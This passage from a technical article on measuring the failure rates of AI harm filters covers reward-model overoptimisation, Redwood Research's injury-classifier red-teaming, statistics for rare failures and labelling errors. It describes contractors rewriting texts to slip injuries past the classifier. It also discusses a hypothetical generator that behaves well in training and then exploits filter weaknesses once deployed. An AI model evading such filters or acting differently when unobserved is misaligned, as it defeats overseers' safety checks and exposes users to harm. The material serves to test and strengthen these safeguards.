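Under the first formula, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that value, where the divergence is four times as large. The divergence for best-of-n sampling is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so if the best result came from choosing among 20 answers, choosing among about 10,000 would be no better than taking the first answer. Larger scorers and more training data delayed the decline. A larger generator had almost no effect on where the peak came.

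Random error in the scorer can't fully explain the decline. If the score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions, choosing high scores still improves quality, only by less than the scores suggest. The real share of the gain is

Var(quality) / [Var(quality) + Var(noise)],

which is 80% if the noise has a quarter of the variance of the quality. For quality to fall, the errors must follow a different pattern, such as a few unusual answers that the scorer rates far too highly. The group of odd texts in the example above has this effect.

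These experiments measured preference rather than harm, and the gold score was another model's rating, so the formulas can't predict a harm classifier's miss rate. The same divergence can also mean different amounts of optimisation, since reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-n sampling to reach the same gain. The story filter's selection was mild compared with the 2022 experiments, where the largest samples reached a divergence of 10. The filter's team used a divergence of 0.5 during development, which is between the values for the best of three and the best of four.

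The problem also occurs without a separate scorer. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested methods that train the generator directly on preferences. The generators' win rates, as judged by GPT-4, followed the same formula as for reinforcement learning.

More labels help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that in a simplified model, the average gain in true quality is at most

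σ√(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the standard deviation of quality among the possible answers, K is the divergence allowed, M is the number of labelled comparisons, and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If K is large and p is 1, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises this limit by less than 40%. Aouad and colleagues therefore advise increasing K only in proportion to the logarithm of pM, because optimising further risks exploiting the scorer's errors.

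The relationship explained 97% to 99% of the variation in tests with scorers of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The tests used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people, so this too is evidence about how one model approximates another. The limit applies to average quality, so a generator could stay well within it and still produce more of the rare harmful texts that its filter misses.

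### Training a generator to suit its filter

A developer can also train the generator to work with the filter. In *Don't Walk the Line*, Ball and Haupt (2025) propose Boundary Guidance, a method for products that replace rejected outputs with a refusal. It trains the generator to avoid texts that score close to the threshold, where they expect the classifier to make most of its errors. The aim is to let through fewer harmful texts and block fewer harmless ones.

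This is a sensible aim, but which errors it reduces depends on the threshold. If a calibrated classifier has a threshold of 0.5, about half of the texts near the threshold are harmful. At the story filter's threshold of about 0.002, nearly all such texts would be harmless, so avoiding them would mainly prevent false alarms.

The method also makes the classifier's scores less useful for testing. Suppose that of 1,000 harmful texts, 800 score high, 150 score near the threshold and 50 score low. The classifier misses half of the 150 and all of the 50, or 125 texts. After training, the generator replaces the 150 with low-scoring texts. If 120 of the replacements are harmless, misses fall to 80. If only 60 are harmless, misses rise to 140. The scores could look the same in both cases, so people have to read the low-scoring texts to find out which has happened.

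### What human attackers achieved against the story filter

In the story filter project, contractors also tried to write snippets that described an injury but got a low score from the classifier, sometimes with a software tool that helped them rewrite text. Ziegler and colleagues added many of these snippets to the training data and measured how long contractors needed to fool the baseline classifier and the one trained on every kind of attack text. The table gives the average time per success, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

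| Classifier | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 13 minutes (12 to 14) | 20 minutes (16 to 24) |
| Trained on all the attack texts | 26 minutes (24 to 29) | 44 minutes (31 to 67) |

Training doubled the time with the tool and multiplied the time without it by 2.2, with an interval from 1.5 to 3.5. (The abstract on the NeurIPS website, also by Ziegler and colleagues, reports a tripling without the tool. The figures here come from the final paper.)

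The main test, in which everyone used the tool, was well designed. Each day, each contractor attacked a randomly assigned classifier without knowing which one it was, and other people confirmed that the successful texts described injuries. The team also gave each classifier about the same total attack time. Stopping after a fixed number of successes per classifier could have given the best attackers more influence on some results than on others.

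The team then ran every classifier on the texts written against the others. A classifier's miss rate on successful attacks against itself is 100% by definition, so only the other results are informative. The final classifier caught most of the attacks that had fooled earlier ones. The attacks that fooled the final classifier also fooled the earlier classifiers nearly as often, so most of its remaining weaknesses existed before the extra training. Testing a new classifier only on its predecessor's misses won't reveal these weaknesses and will make the new classifier look better than it is.

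The extra training made no measurable difference on ordinary outputs, where the classifiers had too few misses to compare. Ziegler told Filan the results were "a little bit disappointing".

### What Redwood later revised

Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* calls the tone of the organisation's original announcement too positive. The project aimed for a system that never produced an injurious completion, as far as the team could tell, but it did not reduce the failure rate on random samples, and blatant failures remained. After the paper came out, a team member spent about 40 minutes with the tool and produced a completion in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of being injurious, which was low enough to pass.

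This qualifies one of the paper's more encouraging results, that successful attacks against the later classifiers were somewhat less severe. A researcher found this by rating ten successful attacks against each classifier without knowing which classifier each had targeted. But the contractors' instructions were to get the lowest score they could while keeping the text injurious, which favoured borderline cases. People who were trying to write blatant cases could still get them past the classifiers.

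Redwood Research also suspects that much of the measured improvement came from the classifier learning to recognise texts written by these attackers. Many contractors found a simple tactic and used it repeatedly, and the team updated the classifier only once while collecting texts with the tool. A classifier could then learn to flag the attackers' style without getting better at detecting injuries. To test for this, a team would need new attackers who had not seen the earlier texts, and harmless texts in the same style to check for false alarms.

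The small classifier had not learned its attack examples well either. At a threshold of 0.5, it classified more than 99% of the tool-assisted validation texts as harmless, although about two thirds of them were injurious. Much of its resistance to attack therefore depended on the very low threshold. Redwood Research does not consider the project a proper negative result, because better training choices might have worked and the classifiers were too small to show much about larger ones.

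### Texts the generator would hardly ever write

The completion about exploding eyes goes on to list patrol vehicles and personal watercraft. A fan fiction generator would hardly ever produce such a sentence, so it is debatable whether the classifier's failure on it matters.

If the generator stays the same, a classifier's failures on texts the generator never writes hardly matter, because those texts add nothing to the failure rate. Ziegler told Filan that staying close to the generator's own texts helps make a classifier reliable in ordinary use, and that a team can automatically remove attack texts that are too strange. Redwood considered training only on texts the generator would plausibly write.

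The team decided against the extra rule for two reasons. The first was practical: contractors would have found it confusing and produced less data. The second was that the generator itself determines which texts are likely. Ziegler was thinking of a generator that behaves well during training while pursuing a different goal, then starts to exploit the filter's weaknesses. Such a generator could start producing texts that were previously unlikely. This was his main reason for separately measuring attack difficulty, which estimates how hard it would be for the generator to get something past the filter if it tried.

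He also linked each measurement to a way such a generator might fail. It might fail only after a clear sign that it was in use rather than in training, and the attack tests are meant to cover this kind of change. Or it might fail at random, so rarely that the failures would probably not show up in testing but would in wide use. Only a very precise measurement of the failure rate on ordinary outputs could reveal that. He saw no reason to think that the story generator was trying to cause harm.

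The argument doesn't depend on a generator with hidden goals, because an ordinary update can also make rare texts common. Suppose that for some prompt, 1 completion in 50,000 is an injury that the filter misses. To raise this share from ε to q, the generator needs a KL divergence of at least

q ln(q/ε) + (1 − q) ln[(1 − q)/(1 − ε)].

A divergence of only about 0.05 is enough to raise it 500-fold, to 1%. The story filter's own selection caused ten times that divergence during development. Gao and colleagues similarly warn that a tiny but well-aimed change can greatly alter a generator's behaviour. A limit on divergence therefore gives little protection against this kind of change, and training that rewards low scores pushes the generator towards it.

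"Unlikely" should also refer to the total probability of similar harmful texts, not the probability of one exact text, because nearly every particular sentence is unlikely. A sentence of 20 tokens with a perplexity of 10, for example, has a probability of 1 in 10^20. Redwood's attackers could write both the prompt and the completion, while a user of the product supplies only the prompt. Testers can therefore give the attackers' prompts to the generator and measure how often it writes something harmful that the classifier lets through. If this happens regularly, users can already cause the failure, however odd the attacker's own completion was.

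Both positions are right, because they concern failure rates at different times. An attack text that the generator never writes shouldn't affect an estimate of the current failure rate, but it is a reason not to assume that the rate will stay the same after the next update.

### Running the tests

Testing first requires a second scorer that is not used to filter outputs, train the generator or choose between versions of it. This scorer should also be trained on different data from the deployed classifier, or the two may make the same mistakes. Suppose an update cuts the share of outputs that the deployed classifier flags from 3.0% to 0.5%, while the second scorer's share falls only from 3.2% to 2.1%. Much of the apparent improvement may then come from harmful outputs becoming harder for the deployed classifier to recognise. The second scorer loses its value once a team uses it to pick the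 best of 20 training runs, because the outputs are then selected against it as well.

People then need to label some of the selected texts. A good sample includes random accepted outputs, the outputs with the lowest scores, and those on which the two scorers disagree. The random outputs show how often harm gets through, and the others help find new kinds of failure. Because the sample is stratified, the team has to weight the labels before combining the three groups in one estimate. Outputs from best-of-N attacks also need human labels, as the audit by Schwinn and colleagues showed.

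The developer needs to collect and label new outputs after every update to the generator, even if the classifier hasn't changed. If the developer can calculate the probability of a text under each generator, it can also check whether the new generator is more likely than the old one to write the old attack texts. This check needs no labels, and a sharp rise in probability is an early warning. The developer should also rerun the attackers' old prompts.

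The report should present attack results separately from the failure rate. A result such as "one success per 26 minutes" can't be converted into a share of outputs, because it depends on the attackers' skill, pay and tools. If the average time per success doubles from 13 to 26 minutes, a thousand hours of attacks will produce about 2,300 successes instead of 4,600. The report should give the total hours or queries, the attackers' experience, the threshold they had to beat, and how severe the successful texts were. It should also count how many clearly different weaknesses the attackers found, since a hundred successes with one tactic may be easier to fix than five with different tactics.

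## How many texts to generate and label

A language model can generate test texts much faster than people can label them, so the size of a test usually depends on the labelling budget. Ziegler and colleagues generated nearly 10 million extra completions to calculate the weights for the story filter, and none of them needed a label. But Ziegler told Filan that collecting two labels for each of the roughly 100,000 test snippets was "kind of expensive".

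A team should decide how many texts to label before it starts. If it keeps labelling until the failure rate looks low enough, it will tend to stop when the measured rate is low by chance, and so report a rate that is too low.

### When a test finds no failures

Suppose that a share r of a filter's accepted texts are harmful. If a team labels n of them, each from a different randomly drawn prompt, the probability that none is harmful is

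(1 − r)^n ≈ e^(−rn).

If a fraction r of accepted texts is harmful, the chance of finding no harmful text among n of them is about e^(−rn), which falls to 5% when rn is about 3. A team that finds none can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. To show that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, the team needs to label about 300,000 accepted texts and find none harmful. With two labels per text and ten seconds per label, that takes nearly 1,700 hours. A bound of 1 in a million would take ten times as long.

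A filter has to be much better than the bound to have a good chance of passing. If its true rate is 0.5 in 100,000, half the bound, a sample of 300,000 texts will contain at least one failure 78% of the time. The team can improve the filter's chances by labelling more texts and allowing a few failures. The table shows how many texts the team needs to label for a bound of 1 in 100,000, and how often a filter would pass.

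| Failures allowed | Texts to label | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.2 in 100,000 | Chance of passing if it is 0.5 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300,000 | 55% | 22% |
| 1 | 474,000 | 75% | 31% |
| 2 | 630,000 | 87% | 39% |
| 5 | 1,051,000 | 98% | 57% |

### What two misses can show

The story filter's baseline classifier accepted roughly 72,700 of the test snippets, and 2 of those were injurious. The observed rate is about 2.8 in 100,000, but the true rate could be quite different. The exact 95% interval runs from about 0.3 to 10 in 100,000. If the true rate were at the lower end, the chance of getting two or more injurious snippets would be 2.5%, and if it were at the upper end, the chance of getting two or fewer would be 2.5%.

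Ziegler and colleagues published an interval of 0 to 7 in 100,000, whose upper limit is below that of the exact interval. They calculated it with a bootstrap, which draws many new samples from the test set, with repeats, and measures how much the result varies. Their estimate was weighted and the exact interval is not, but the weights explain little of the difference. Without weights, a bootstrap sample would contain no misses about 13.5% of the time and more than five about 1.7% of the time. Five misses in 72,700 texts is 6.9 in 100,000, almost the published upper limit.

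The bootstrap gives too low an upper limit because it treats the observed rate as the true one. A filter with a true rate of 9 in 100,000 would produce two or fewer misses in about 4% of tests this size, so two misses don't rule out that rate. The lower limit of zero is also wrong, since the filter has already let two injuries through. If the test had found no misses, every bootstrap sample would have had none either, and the interval would have been 0 to 0 however small the test.

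The test may also have failed to include misses with high weights, as the study acknowledges. By the rule of three, if a test of this size finds no misses with a weight of 100, the average number in such tests could still be as high as three. Three such misses would add about 300 failures per 100,000, a hundred times the published estimate. This is an extreme case, but the exact interval doesn't cover it either, because it ignores the weights.

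These counts are too small to rank the classifiers. The classifier trained on handwritten attack texts missed the same two injuries as the baseline and one more, so the difference is a single snippet. For a difference to be significant at the usual 5% level, one classifier would have to catch at least six harmful texts that the other missed, and miss none that the other caught.

Suppose the true numbers of misses were 2 and 3 per 100,000 snippets. If the worse classifier missed everything the better one did, plus one more per 100,000, a test would need about 800,000 snippets for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the two classifiers missed entirely different texts, it would need nearly 4 million.

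### Errors in the labels

When failures are this rare, a few wrong labels can outnumber them. If labellers wrongly marked 1 in 10,000 of the accepted harmless snippets as injurious, they would create about seven false misses on average, whereas the study counted only two misses in total. The study's labels were probably better than that, because at that error rate there would be only about a 2% chance of two or fewer false misses.

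Double labelling removes most careless errors. If each labeller independently marks 1 in 1,000 harmless texts as harmful, 72,700 harmless texts with one label each would produce about 73 false misses. If two people label each text and a third, equally accurate person settles disagreements, the expected number falls to about 0.2.

Using a second labeller and a tie-breaker doesn't help with ambiguous texts, because the labellers no longer make independent mistakes. If 1 in 5,000 accepted texts could reasonably be labelled either way, there would be about 15 of them, and two labellers and a tie-breaker who each chose at random would still mark about seven as harmful. Ambiguity is also more common in some kinds of text. In the story filter project, the two labellers disagreed on 0.39% of the ordinary test snippets but on 10.2% of the attack texts.

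Labellers can also overlook harm, which makes a filter look safer than it is. In one of the study's attack texts, John promises to send a text message about the weather if he manages to wound a man, and in the completion Sara receives a message predicting snow. The message implies that John wounded the man, but a labeller reading quickly could easily miss that, as the classifier did. If labellers overlook the same kinds of harm as the classifier, those failures won't be counted.

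Redwood screened labellers by asking them to label ten snippets with known answers. This test can show whether someone has understood the task, but a person who gets 5% of labels wrong would still pass about 60% of the time. By the rule of three, a labeller would have to label 3,000 known harmless texts without an error to show that they mislabel fewer than 1 in 1,000.

The team should have a more careful reader check every text it counts as a miss. There are usually only a few, so this takes little time. But these checks can only lower the measured failure rate, so the reader should also check a random sample of the accepted texts that labellers marked as harmless.

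Labellers need an "Unsure" option, which the story filter's test lacked. The team can then calculate the failure rate twice, counting unsure cases as harmless under a strict rule and as harmful under a broad one. The story filter's baseline would have one miss under the strict rule (the line about Alex) and two under the broad rule (that line and the "past life" line). The classifier trained on tool-assisted rewrites would have no misses under the strict rule, but its failure rate could still be as high as about 4 in 100,000.

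### Labelling some texts more often than others

A random sample spends most of the labels on texts that are obviously harmless. To avoid this, a team can divide the accepted texts into groups by classifier score and label a larger share of the groups where it expects more misses. Each labelled text then gets a weight equal to 1 divided by its probability of selection, so a text from a group where the team labels 1 in 20 counts as 20 texts. (If the filter resamples, this has to be multiplied by the weight for its repeated draws.)

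The table gives an example with a million accepted texts and 20,000 labels.

| Classifier's score | Accepted texts | Labelled texts | Weight | Harmful texts found | Estimated harmful texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 20,000 | 10,000 | 2 | 15 | 30 |
| Middle | 120,000 | 6,000 | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| Lowest | 860,000 | 4,000 | 215 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 20,000 | – | 16 | 50 |

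The estimated failure rate is 5 in 100,000. A random sample of 20,000 texts would contain one harmful text on average.

If the true numbers of harmful texts in the three groups are 30, 20 and 0, the estimate has a standard error of about 2 in 100,000, compared with 5 in 100,000 for a random sample of the same size. A random sample would need about six times as many labels to be as precise.

The random sample is more precise if the classifier is confidently wrong often enough. Suppose there are still 50 harmful texts, but 30 of them are in the lowest group. The standard error of the grouped sample is then about 8 in 100,000. The team has an 87% chance of finding none of those 30 texts, and its estimate then averages only 2 in 100,000. If it finds one, that text alone adds 21.5 in 100,000 to the estimate.

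The team can't tell from its results which situation it is in. If it finds no harmful texts among 4,000 in the lowest group, the rate there could still be as high as 3 in 4,000. That would mean 645 harmful texts in the whole group, which would add about 65 failures per 100,000. A random sample of 20,000 texts with one harmful text would give an upper bound of about 24 in 100,000, so the stratified test gives a weaker guarantee even though its estimate looks more precise.

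Stratified labelling gives an unbiased estimate of the failure rate as long as every accepted text has a known chance of being selected, and it can be much more precise than random sampling. Labelling only flagged texts doesn't meet this condition. Ziegler and colleagues write that there is probably no unbiased method except random sampling, which is too strong if taken literally. But they are right that an improvement isn't guaranteed, because the best way to divide the labels depends on where the misses are.

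A sensible compromise is to spend half the labels on a random sample of all accepted texts and the rest on those near the threshold. In the worst case, the standard error would be only about 1.4 times that of a fully random sample. The team can also use a different classifier's scores to form the groups, which may pick out some texts that the deployed classifier gets confidently wrong.

### Estimating much rarer failures

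Random and stratified sampling both need some failures in the labelled sample. When failures are too rare for this, Ziegler and colleagues suggest methods similar to adaptive multilevel splitting, and they would accept some bias in return for more precision. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues applied adaptive multilevel splitting to image classifiers in 2018.

Multilevel splitting breaks one very rare event into several more common ones. It requires a score s that rises as a text gets closer to failure, and a series of levels, L₁ to L_K, with failure at the last. The probability of failure is then

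P(s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) × … × P(s ≥ L_K | s ≥ L_(K−1)).

The program starts with, say, 1,000 random texts and sets the first level so that a tenth of them reach it. It replaces the rest with copies of that tenth. It then makes small random changes to the copies, rejecting any change that takes a text below the level, and sets the next level in the same way. After five rounds, the level is one that about 1 in 100,000 random texts would reach. In the ideal case, the standard error is about 21% of the estimate. Random sampling would need more than 2 million texts for the same precision.

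A suitable score is hard to find for a harm filter. A failure is a harmful text that the classifier accepts, so the score has to measure harm separately from the classifier. People can't rate thousands of altered texts in every round. A second model could, but the result would be the rate at which that model labels accepted texts harmful, including its mistakes. The random changes must also produce texts with the same probabilities as the generator, which is hard because changing even one word can turn a sentence into nonsense.

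In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) avoided the need for labels by studying a simpler kind of event. They estimated how often a random input makes a particular token the model's most likely next token. They used three small language models, eight kinds of input and tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs of each kind. They then allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs of the model.

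Two of the four methods used importance sampling, which searches for inputs that produce the token and corrects for the search with likelihood ratios. The other two estimated the probability from the model's internal numbers or its token scores, without finding an input that produces the token. One of these split the internal numbers for each input into two parts and combined every first part with every second part. This turned 65,536 samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, but it assumes that the two parts are independent. Importance sampling did best, followed by the recombination method. The fourth method, which fitted a normal distribution to differences in token scores, was hardly better than a constant guess.

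In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) applied multilevel splitting to the same task. Their method makes small changes to the model's internal numbers rather than to the input text, guided by a distribution fitted to ordinary inputs. The score is the target token's lead over the highest-ranked other token. When they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, splitting did better than recombination on two of the models and about equally well on the third. Recombination tends to overestimate, so it did better when they penalised underestimates much more heavily.

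They also found that importance sampling often gave an estimate of zero for the rarest tokens, which seems to conflict with Wu and Hilton's ranking. The main reason is probably that the two teams scored the estimates differently. Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities, which replaced the zeros with small positive numbers. A developer testing a real filter doesn't know the true probabilities and can't make this adjustment, so the results without it are more relevant.

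Both studies differ greatly from a test of a harm filter. Wu and Hilton chose each input token independently and looked at only one output token, whereas harm usually depends on a whole passage. Splitting gives unbiased estimates in theory, but Parulekar and Liu's version does so only if the fitted distribution is correct, and they traced some severe underestimates to errors in that distribution. Their method also produces internal numbers rather than texts that a person could read and check.

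### Estimating the risk of each prompt

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a particular prompt leads to harm. The researchers sent 313 harmful requests to five chatbots without any jailbreak. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose its most likely next token. With 10,000 random samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo 3 7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

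They used importance sampling on whole answers. They drew answers from an altered version of the model that was more likely to comply, then used likelihood ratios to estimate the rate for the original model. They matched the estimates from random sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

The StrongREJECT judge decided which answers were harmful, so false alarms over the 10,000 attempts could account for part of these rates, as in best-of-N attacks. The match with random sampling can't rule this out, because both estimates used the same judge. To check, people would need to read a sample of the flagged answers, which is practical because importance sampling makes flagged answers much more common.

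Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict failures that had not yet appeared. They estimated the failure probability p of each prompt in a small test, then forecast the highest p in a much larger set of prompts. For this they converted each p to

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

and fitted a straight line to the ten highest values, with the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high on the other axis.

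For example, suppose the worst 1 in 100 prompts fail at least 0.01% of the time, and the worst 1 in 1,000 at least 0.1% of the time. Then −ln p falls by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. If it falls by another quarter with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts, the worst 1 in 100,000 will fail at least 2% of the time.

In their main tests, they used up to 1,000 prompts to forecast the probability of a specific harmful answer across up to 90,000. The forecast for the worst prompt was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and it was too low 34% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. A simpler method that fitted a single distribution to all the prompts had an average error of a factor of about 250.

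The forecasts assume that the larger set of prompts comes from the same distribution as the test, so they can't predict what happens after a change of users or generator. Jones and colleagues also tested the forecasts only on sets up to a thousand times larger than the original. In most of their experiments, they could calculate each probability directly from the model's token probabilities. But a harm filter can fail on many different texts, so a team would usually have to sample and judge many outputs per prompt. Sampling 100 outputs for each of 1,000 prompts would mean labelling 100,000 texts, as many as in the story filter's whole test.

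### Many completions of one prompt

Completions of the same prompt are not independent evidence, even though generating 100 for each prompt is an easy way to get a large test set. A prompt that leads to one failure is more likely than others to lead to another. Jones and colleagues observe that much of the risk often comes from the few prompts with the highest failure probabilities. Angell and colleagues found that even rewording a request without trying to trick the model could change the probability of a harmful response by several orders of magnitude.

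Suppose that 1 prompt in 2,000 is dangerous and leads to a harmful output 10% of the time, while the others never do. The overall failure rate is 5 in 100,000. A test with 300,000 different prompts and one output for each would almost certainly find failures. A test with 3,000 prompts and 100 outputs for each produces the same number of texts but has a 22% chance of including no dangerous prompts. In that case, a team that applied the rule of three to the 300,000 texts would claim a failure rate below 1 in 100,000, which is a fifth of the true rate.

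The usual correction divides the number of texts by the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of completions per prompt and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two completions of the same prompt. In the example, ρ is 0.1 and the design effect is 10.9, so the 300,000 texts are worth about 27,500 independent ones. The rule of three then gives a bound of about 11 in 100,000. But a test without failures provides no way to estimate ρ. The safest approach is to apply the rule to the 3,000 prompts, which gives a bound of 1 in 1,000.

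To estimate the overall failure rate, it is usually best to label one output per prompt, as in the story filter's test. Extra outputs are more useful after a failure, to find out whether the prompt fails often or rarely. Prompts can also resemble each other. HateBench sent each model 1,836 requests, but they came from only six templates, so they provide much less evidence than 1,836 requests from different users. When calculating an interval, the team should treat all the texts from one template, user or story as a group, and report the number of groups as well as the number of texts.
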